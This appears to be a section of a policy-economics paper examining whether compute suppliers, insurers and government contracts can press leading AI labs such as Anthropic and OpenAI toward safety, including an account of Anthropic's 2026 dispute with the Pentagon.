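Suppliers already provide money on terms that reward growth. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the additional money depends partly on Anthropic reaching revenue targets and that Google can defer payments tied to them. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, released in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest in normal conditions and 13 percent during a "breach period" under the contract, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

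These are selective incentives, but they discourage restraint. A pause that reduced revenue could delay Google's money, and one that led Anthropic to take less capacity could delay Amazon's. The effect is probably small for now, because Anthropic has regularly exceeded the revenue targets, had drawn none of Google's additional money by the end of June, and has plenty of cash.

The take-or-pay contracts matter more, because they make restraint more expensive. The $70.7 billion due over twelve months averages $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic must pay this whether or not it releases a new model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed costs with customers who can leave at any time. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a growth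 scenario near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. That margin could also allow it to absorb a delay, provided demand turns out better than the pessimistic scenario.

Suppliers also own part of the company whose products they would be delaying. Amazon values its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). If a forced delay reduced that value by 1 percent, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion. The rent matters less to Amazon, since Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue. Amazon's stake also doesn't give it much say in Anthropic, because the company's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

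Google would face a further difficulty because it sells competing models, which would gain if Anthropic slowed down. If Google told Anthropic to slow down for safety's sake, Anthropic would doubt the motive, and so might a competition authority. The prospectus mentions the more ordinary risk that cloud companies may "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage. A supplier that did so would slow Anthropic down while speeding up its own work, with no obvious benefit to safety.

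Suppliers have cut off customers on principle before, though not for developing technology too fast. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division dropped Parler, a small social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and the site was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Parler, which had few alternatives, suffered more than the unit, which had another large cloud to go to, as we would expect from the argument about outside options.

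Microsoft's early relationship with OpenAI came closer to a safety condition. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. But in June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed the report, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. In this one case, a supplier with unusual influence over a leading lab was in at least as much of a hurry as the lab.

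### Smaller labs and public compute

Some smaller developers depend on a single source far more than Anthropic does. In December 2024, the Canadian government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses. The money was to buy computing capacity in a new data centre in Canada run by CoreWeave. The government's decision influenced both how much compute Cohere could buy and where.

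Universities can depend even more on the state for compute. Researchers at the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained an open model called Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and released it in September 2025. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips but also serves climate scientists and other researchers. A public body that decides who gets time on such a machine can ask for a safety plan, an outside evaluation or a delayed release, and few applicants could pay for a training run of that size commercially.

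Mistral is an exception to this pattern. In June 2025 it announced its own computing business, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips at a site south of Paris, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million towards a data centre there. Although its revenue is far below Anthropic's, Mistral is trying to own a larger share of its compute than Anthropic does. It still depends on lenders, Nvidia and a European public investor, but a cloud company would have less influence over it than over many larger firms. Whether a lab owns its compute depends partly on strategy and, in Mistral's case, on customers who want a supplier outside American control.

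Several governments offer researchers and start-ups free or subsidised computing time. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and the European Union gives start-ups access to public supercomputers through its AI factories. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 1.7 percent of the number in Anthropic's June agreement with SpaceX. Governments can impose almost any condition on the labs that need these programmes, but like the shared cluster in the earlier example, the programmes are too small to interest a leading lab. Making one large enough would mean subsidising the companies that need the money least.

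### Making cloud access conditional by law

If suppliers will not impose safety conditions by choice, a government could require them to. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The companies would secure the systems they host, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check what customers tell regulators, and enforce rules by limiting access. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, since it bills for them, so it can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data or code.

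In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers. The department had not finalised the rule when President Joe Biden left office, and on his first day back Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have let data centre operators export large numbers of chips if they met security standards. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign customers who use restricted chips remotely.

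These measures addressed foreign access and security, and none made an American lab's access to the cloud depend on how carefully it developed its models. The cloud rule would not have affected Anthropic's contracts with Amazon or OpenAI's with Microsoft. The burden would have fallen more on foreign start-ups that rent from American clouds, so in practice the rule would have affected more marginal labs than leaders.

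A domestic version could do the opposite if it applied only to very large training runs. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each fragment of text in the training data. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion fragments, so it needed roughly

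6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A cloud rule with that threshold would exempt the Swiss universities and cover the largest runs at Anthropic and OpenAI. The prediction that conditions on compute bind marginal labs most would then be wrong, because lawmakers would have written them for leaders.

If a rule of this kind covered only the sale of computing services, Google could still train a model on its own chips without permission, while Anthropic would need permission to train one on chips it rents from Google. The burden would fall on the leaders that rent, and Google would be enforcing the rules on its own competitors. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the rule to every large data centre, including those that a company uses only for itself. They could also require checks built into the chips, which would cover both owners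 and renters.

The law would also have to override private contracts. A supplier that cuts off a customer voluntarily risks breaching a take-or-pay agreement, but it usually has a defence if the law required the cutoff. Legislation could therefore let suppliers withhold capacity that their contracts oblige them to provide. Among suppliers in the same country, it would also remove the commercial objection that a careful supplier who cuts off a customer only sends it to a careless one.

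### Chips and power

Even Google doesn't manufacture its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. If either company refused to supply its products, every frontier leader would be affected. The effect would be slow, since chips already in data centres would keep running, but a lab that couldn't buy the next generation would fall behind competitors that could. Neither company has much reason to refuse a paying customer for the sake of AI safety.

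Electricity suppliers have influence mainly before a data centre opens. Some of Anthropic's arrangements for power and dedicated data centres run for 20 years, while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five. Some of the planned sites would have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic would pay for the fuel. Once such a contract is in force, the power company has little more freedom to add conditions than a cloud company does. But a new site may need a grid connection, a permit for its generators and the consent of local authorities. Google and Meta need these too, however much of their compute they own.

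## Can the leading labs do without outside insurance?

Besides chips and power, a lab needs a way to pay when its products cause harm. The argument's second premise is that frontier leaders can cover such losses from their own funds. They can pay for a lawsuit that costs a few billion dollars, but neither they nor any insurer could pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions. For losses between those sizes, OpenAI, at least, seems to have wanted more insurance than it could buy, and an insurer's conditions might influence a leader there.

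### How an insurer can reward safety

An insurance policy has a premium, which the customer pays each year, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay out. Suppose an insurer sells a lab a policy with a $100 million limit against an accident that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The insurer expects to pay out $2 million a year, and it charges somewhat more to cover its expenses and profit. If outside testing would cut the chance to 1 percent, the insurer can take about $1 million off the premium of any lab that tests. It can also refuse to insure labs that don't test, or exclude harm caused by untested models.

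Insurers have a reason to check what customers tell them, because they lose money if it is false. Around 2021, after a wave of ransomware claims, many insurers began requiring businesses to use a second proof of identity at login before selling them insurance against hacking. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of this safeguard, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. But the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little incentive to make their customers safer.

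The policy limit also caps the discount an insurer would offer on its premium for safety, since the insurer can't save more than the claims it would have paid. In the earlier example, the large lab needed $3 billion to accept a three-month delay, which would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer with a $300 million policy on that lab would save $300,000 in expected claims, so it could offer a discount of about that much. A $3 billion discount would require a policy limit of $3 trillion, while reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024.

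The insurer could threaten to cancel the policy, but a $300 million policy is worth far less than $3 billion to a company of that size unless customers or lenders require one. Ordinary insurance can therefore give a leading lab enough reason to invest in testing, security and record-keeping, but not to accept a long delay.

### Paying one's own losses

Rich companies can insure themselves because a loss that would bankrupt a small firm is an ordinary expense for them. They also avoid paying premiums that cover an insurer's expenses and profit. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle privacy claims. Its parent company, Alphabet, made more than $130 billion in profit that year, so the settlement equaled about four days of profit.

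Many large companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which invests the money until a claim arrives. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth*, traces the practice to oil and gas companies, which pioneered captives about fifty years ago to cover oil spills and other hard-to-insure disasters. More than 6,000 captives now write about $240 billion of premiums worldwide. The broker Marsh expects AI data centres to bring rapid growth, because some sites are larger than anything traditional insurers have had to cover. These captives cover construction, storms, property and liability at the site, not what a customer does with a model.

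A lab that insures itself through a captive, an insurer it alone owns, still bears the whole loss unless the captive passes part of the risk to reinsurers. Reinsurers will ask questions of their own, so the lab might still face some outside scrutiny.

The oil company BP shows how far self-insurance can go. In the early 1990s it stopped buying insurance for most losses above $10 million and kept it for smaller ones. In a 1993 article, the economists Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith explained that insurers handled many small claims efficiently, but BP knew more about its largest risks than they did and could afford to bear them. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP had leased, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. BP put the total cost at about $65 billion by 2018 and sold many of its assets to pay, but it survived.

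BP had a strong financial incentive to prevent the accident because it would have to pay for it. A lab that insures itself has the same incentive to prevent any loss it can afford. But it doesn't get an insurer's second opinion, which is most useful when a company has misjudged its own risk.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have

In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Dey (2025), summarising a *Financial Times* report for Reuters, wrote that Anthropic was partly using its own funds to cover potential settlements. EconoFact noted that the exact share Anthropic was covering itself was unclear. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's IPO prospectus later confirmed that insurance had not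 paid the full amount.

Anthropic's ability to pay its own losses has grown quickly. In the month the settlement received preliminary approval, Anthropic announced it had raised $13 billion, so the settlement equaled more than a tenth of its newest funding. A year later, the settlement equaled about 1 percent of its cash and short-term investments. Most of that money came from investors rather than profits, since Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all, according to Mowshowitz. But it owes its suppliers more than half of its cash within a year, so it could not spend all of it on claims.

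Anthropic does not describe itself as safely self-insured. It warned in its IPO prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). This is only moderate evidence that Anthropic has tried to buy more coverage, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits.

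Anthropic also acts a little like an insurer. Sellers reports that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses without limit. AI companies commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, for example. Such a promise could increase what the lab has to pay after a widespread failure, and it is worth more from a company with Anthropic's cash than from a start-up.

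Leading labs may find it harder to do without directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders when shareholders or others sue them personally. Sellers notes that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, restricts a company's power to reimburse its directors for settling lawsuits brought on the company's behalf, so directors usually want an outside policy. But companies have substitutes for one. Since 2022 Delaware has let them provide the cover through a captive insurer, and in 2020 Elon Musk personally covered Tesla's directors because the company thought insurers were charging too much. An insurer selling this cover would worry more about misleading statements to investors than about the speed of AI development.

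The evidence on OpenAI comes mostly from unnamed people. Some told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses from lawsuits. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared the $300 million with the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors, which is 200 times as much. According to Dey, OpenAI had considered setting aside some investor money for claims and discussed forming a captive insurer. Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said that insurers generally lacked the capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has some interest in describing a shortage, but the people who knew OpenAI's policy gave a similar account.

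### Declining cover and failing to find it

The premise that leading labs can insure themselves conflates not wanting outside insurance with being unable to get enough of it. Ordinary insurers have little influence over a lab in either position. But if someone offered a large new policy with safety conditions attached, a lab that had looked for cover and failed to find it might change its behaviour to qualify, while one that had already decided against insurance would ignore the offer.

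The same company can be in both positions, depending on the size of the loss. BP could have insured against a $100 million loss but chose not to, while insurers at the time offered little cover for losses above roughly $500 million. Anthropic took in more than $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it hardly needs an insurer for a $50 million claim. A $20 billion policy would be valuable to it, because a claim of that size would use up money it needs for suppliers. A $10 trillion disaster would ruin Anthropic even with that policy, and its shareholders would gain little by paying for insurance whose payout went entirely to the victims.

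Insurance conditions could therefore influence leading labs most when the insurance covers losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. An insurer might charge $250 million a year for full cover, and the lab might be willing to pay up to $400 million to avoid the uncertainty. If the lab had no other way to get the cover, losing it would leave the lab $150 million a year worse off. The lab would therefore spend up to that much on meeting the insurer's conditions, which is enough for a thorough outside audit and much better security but not for a three-month delay.

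### Why insurers are pulling back

Few insurers seem ready to sell a policy of that size. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Before such exclusions, many business policies did not mention AI, so a customer could argue that the policy covered AI-related claims.

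Insurers usually set premiums by studying past losses, but EconoFact points out that they lack reliable data on AI incidents. They also depend on losses being mostly independent. A house fire in Ohio does not make one in Texas more likely, so an insurer that covers a million houses can predict its yearly claims fairly well. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could harm all of them in the same week. Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

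The exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as the labs. A bank whose own insurer won't cover its chatbot will want the chatbot's supplier to bear more of the risk. A leading lab can back an indemnity with its own money, but a start-up's indemnity is worth little if a large claim would bankrupt it, so the start-up needs outside insurance. The exclusions could therefore make leading labs more attractive suppliers and small labs more willing to accept an insurer's conditions.

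Some companies are trying to sell such policies. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC, an American start-up, has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed security and reliability standard for AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. Neely lists data leaks and false statements among the risks an insurer would price, and concludes that businesses will not deploy an agent that nobody will insure. This may be true of an unknown start-up's agent, but it does not fit Anthropic, which took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026 even though it says its insurance might be insufficient.

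Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats the retreat mainly as an economic problem. His paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes four policy interventions to build a robust American market for AI insurance. He wants insurance to speed up AI adoption rather than slow it. Insurers in such a market could still give careful labs better terms, and individual products might become safer. But if his proposals work as intended, companies will adopt AI faster, which gives the leading labs more revenue to lose by pausing.

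*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes making up for the shortage of data on extreme losses by having insurers price hypothetical cases of the most severe AI risks, as the government has had them do for terrorist attacks. Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they could not estimate the risk. A 2002 federal law required them to offer the cover again and committed the government to pay part of any very large loss. Such estimates for AI would not make any lab more careful unless someone charged the lab for the risk, but they could supply a starting point for the fees in Trout's plan for state insurance, which relies on a survey of experts.

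### Labs with too little to lose

A small lab may not want insurance at all. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. Because it can lose no more than it owns, it ignores part of the harm it might cause. Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care, engages in too much risky activity, and has too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

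The effect can be large. Suppose two labs each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the law makes each lab pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. One lab is worth $50 million and the other $200 billion. Either could halve the chance by spending $2 million a year on better security. A fair premium here is one that equals the expected claims.

| In $ millions a year | Lab worth $50 million | Lab worth $200 billion |
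|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | 10 | 10 |
| Lab's own expected loss | 0.5 | 10 |
| Fair premium for full cover | 10 | 10 |
| Value to the lab of halving the chance | 0.25 | 5 |
| Cost of halving the chance | 2 | 2 |
| Improves security without insurance? | No | Yes |

The small lab's owners would lose money by paying $10 million for insurance that saves them half a million. The large lab could afford the policy but might also decline it, because an insurer would charge more than the fair premium and the lab can easily bear a $1 billion loss. If it does decline, neither lab has insurance, but only the large one improves its security.

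This weakens the claim that insurance binds small labs most, because a safety condition attached to a policy does not affect a lab that does not want the policy. The claim works better if customers or the law require every lab to have cover, but then the required amount matters a great deal. In the example, halving the chance of an accident lowers the fair premium by half a percent of the policy limit and saves the small lab another $250,000 of its own expected losses. Together, these savings reach the $2 million cost of better security only if the required cover is at least $350 million. Business contracts often require suppliers to have a few million dollars of cover, which would not be enough to change the lab's decision.

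Compulsory insurance can also backfire. If the insurer cannot tell whether a lab has improved its security, it charges careful and careless labs the same premium. The policy then also protects the small lab's own $50 million, so the lab has even less reason to be careful. Shavell recognised this problem, which could be serious for AI because outsiders find it hard to judge a lab's safety work.

Many AI start-ups are less judgment-proof than the small lab in the table. The small lab in the earlier example was worth $4 billion, so its owners could lose far more than $1 billion in a lawsuit. But much of an AI start-up's value comes from its staff, whom creditors cannot seize. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection's employees without buying the company. If a lawsuit threatened to ruin a lab, its researchers could continue much of their work at a competitor.

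Even the leading labs could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion, ten times the value of the large lab in the earlier example, and a three-month delay would lower its chance by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would cost the lab $4 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm. The lab would still refuse to delay, because only $1 billion of that expected harm would fall on its owners. Changes in liability law could not solve this problem on their own, since no court can collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion.

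### A mutual insurer for AI companies

Cristian Trout and two founders of AIUC, Kvist and Dattani, want frontier AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, who share each other's losses. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), they argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the risks of frontier AI. Most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

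Sharing losses gives each lab a financial interest in the others' care. Suppose five labs form a mutual insurer that splits any loss of up to $50 billion equally, and each lab has a 1 percent chance per year of a $50 billion loss. Each lab's average cost is $500 million a year, with or without the mutual. But as a member, it pays $10 billion whenever any lab has an accident, and would owe $50 billion at once only if all five had accidents together. If one member's chance of an accident rises to 3 percent, the average cost for every member becomes $700 million. The four careful labs would each pay an extra $200 million a year because of the fifth lab's carelessness, so they would have good reason to raise its premium or make it improve. The mutual would help much less if all five labs relied on the same flawed technique and had their accidents in the same year.

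The closest precedent is the American nuclear industry, whose operators set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. It now insures the country's commercial nuclear plants against damage and long shutdowns. The mutual requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and rates plants. It considers those ratings when it sets premiums, so both large and small operators pay more if they run a plant badly.

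These operators could not easily have chosen to insure themselves. Federal regulations require about $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor site after an accident. The Price-Anderson Act also requires liability insurance, and if losses from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the first $500 million of cover, every operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor. In return, the act caps what the industry has to pay. AI labs currently have neither a comparable duty to insure nor a comparable cap on their liability, so they have less reason to join a mutual.

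OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain more from joining than Google would. Both could face claims larger than the cover insurers will sell them, while Google's parent, Alphabet, could pay a $50 billion loss from about five months' profit. All three would hesitate to let competitors examine their accidents or judge whether their models meet a standard. Competition law might be less of an obstacle than for other agreements, because US law partly exempts the business of insurance where the states regulate it. But the exemption does not cover boycotts, and a court might not regard a joint decision to delay new models as insurance.

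The proposal could also benefit its authors commercially. Two of the three, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, helped found AIUC, which sells the kind of standard and insurance that a mutual would make more familiar. They have reason to be optimistic about what insurance can achieve, but they also have practical experience of trying to insure AI.

A mutual can punish a member by charging it more or expelling it, but an expelled member can look for other cover. In 1781 the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer, stopped insuring houses with trees in front because the trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, some of the owners founded a rival mutual that would cover such houses. A leading AI lab that was expelled could go back to paying its own losses without finding another insurer, unless the law required membership or equivalent cover.

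The financial terms might also keep small labs out. A lab worth $4 billion could not credibly promise to pay $10 billion, a fifth of a $50 billion loss. If the mutual instead scaled each member's share to its size, the leaders would bear most of the cost of a small member's accident and would probably insist on strict conditions before letting a small lab join.

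## How much do the leading labs need government contracts?

Government contracts are a clearer test than insurance, because a leading lab lost them in 2026 and carried on. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models, so the government cut off its contracts. The company had expected public-sector sales in 2026 to equal only about 4 percent of its yearly revenue at the time, so the premise that leaders can do without these contracts looks mostly right. But the government also scared some of Anthropic's private customers, and the company's executives feared losing far more revenue from them.

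### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to the same amount each. The software company Palantir was already running Anthropic's model Claude on classified military systems. Anthropic relaxed some of its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

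In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Officials more often give that label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

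OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later (Huamani, 2026). It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism from users and staff, it amended the wording on surveillance within days. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard earlier in February.

Anthropic and the Pentagon may also have come close to a deal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a March 4 email in which the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Anthropic "we are very close here." Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

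Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.

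The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors run for it, but Lin's ruling leaves other agencies free to buy Claude.

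### Direct and indirect losses

A lab depends on government directly for what agencies pay it, and indirectly for revenue from contractors and other customers who might leave in response to government action. Anthropic's executives estimated both amounts in court declarations in March, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published extracts.

The finance chief, Krishna Rao, projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from Pentagon work alone. The head of public-sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He also warned that public-sector revenue, which he had expected to exceed half a billion dollars a year, might disappear if defence contractors cut ties. Rao wrote that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple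 billions of dollars."

The table compares these estimates with two measures of Anthropic's size. In February 2026 the company's annualized revenue was about $14 billion. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about $50 billion. The ranges in the first and last rows are assumptions about what "hundreds of millions" and "multiple billions" mean.

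| Revenue at risk | Share of $14 billion (yearly rate in February) | Share of $50 billion (approximate 2026 total) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon work: $200 million to $500 million | 1–4% | 0.4–1% |
| All public-sector sales: $500 million | 4% | 1% |
| Whole business: $2 billion to $5 billion | 14–36% | 4–10% |

The February column is more relevant to Anthropic's decision, because Amodei could not have known how fast revenue would grow. Even in February, the company could easily have survived without the Pentagon's money. Losing a third of its revenue would have been far more serious, especially because it still depended on investors.

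The executives had reason to estimate high, since they were asking a judge to prevent serious harm, but they also gave specific examples. The chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, described a partner that switched to a rival's model for a project at the US Food and Drug Administration. The switch cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected business. Talks with financial institutions over about $180 million in business stalled. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers asked about the consequences of being associated with Anthropic.

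Anthropic has since been vaguer about the damage. Defense News reported in September that the company said the designation had cost it billions. In its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to investor lawsuits, Anthropic wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses," as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

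The dispute has done no obvious damage to Anthropic's total revenue. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue was at least 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026), but there is no clear sign that the dispute was the reason. Revenue might still have grown even faster without the dispute. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so when one customer left, it could sell the capacity to another or rent less at high short-term prices. It therefore probably lost less in profit than in sales.

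These results can't show how much the full penalty would have hurt Anthropic, because Lin blocked the broadest parts of it within weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold military cloud contracts. If they had followed Hegseth's order to contractors literally, they would have had to stop selling computing capacity to Anthropic, which would have hurt the company far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. All three said in early March that they would keep offering Claude for non-military work.

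Some contractors may avoid Claude even where no rule requires it. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for its own payroll has to make sure nobody uses it on a military project, and switching suppliers may be easier.

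### Could a contract pay for a delay?

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. By the earlier estimate, a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion in sales alone. Even if serving the Pentagon cost nothing, the contract would cover only about 6 percent of those lost sales. But it would easily pay for an outside audit or a detailed safety plan, so a leader might well accept those as conditions.

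The indirect losses are larger. Losing $2 billion to $5 billion of private business would be comparable to losing the sales from a three-month delay, so the threat of it could conceivably persuade a leader to accept such a delay. But an agency can't make that threat through an ordinary tender. In Anthropic's case, it took a national security label and an order to every military contractor, and Lin found that the government had used its powers unlawfully. To use similar pressure for safety, a government would probably need a new law that applied the same standard to every lab.

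Present revenue also understates what government business is worth to a lab. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their products for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The labs presumably wanted goodwill in Washington and users who would later become paying customers. Ramasamy had projected that Anthropic's public-sector business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. People familiar with the dispute told Axios that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts. Those sources were unnamed, and several hoped to revive the talks. Still, a leading lab that expects this much growth has more to lose than its current government sales.

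### Why did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the contract, as we would expect if leaders can afford to forgo government business. But the dispute differs from a selective incentive for safety because the government was penalising a lab for keeping limits. A lab that refuses to drop a safety limit might gladly accept a reward for adding one. The cost of complying, *C* in the earlier inequality, was also unusual. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have delayed any model or reduced sales. The cost would have come from abandoning a public commitment and perhaps from losing staff and customers who cared about it. We can therefore infer little from the refusal about how Anthropic would respond if an agency offered it a contract in return for slowing down.

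OpenAI and xAI both accepted the standard that Anthropic rejected, though they too could have done without the Pentagon's money. Wealth may have made it possible for Anthropic to refuse, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic did. A likely reason is the convictions of its founders and staff. The founders have since secured their control. According to the prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors who wanted the government's business back would find it hard to overrule them.

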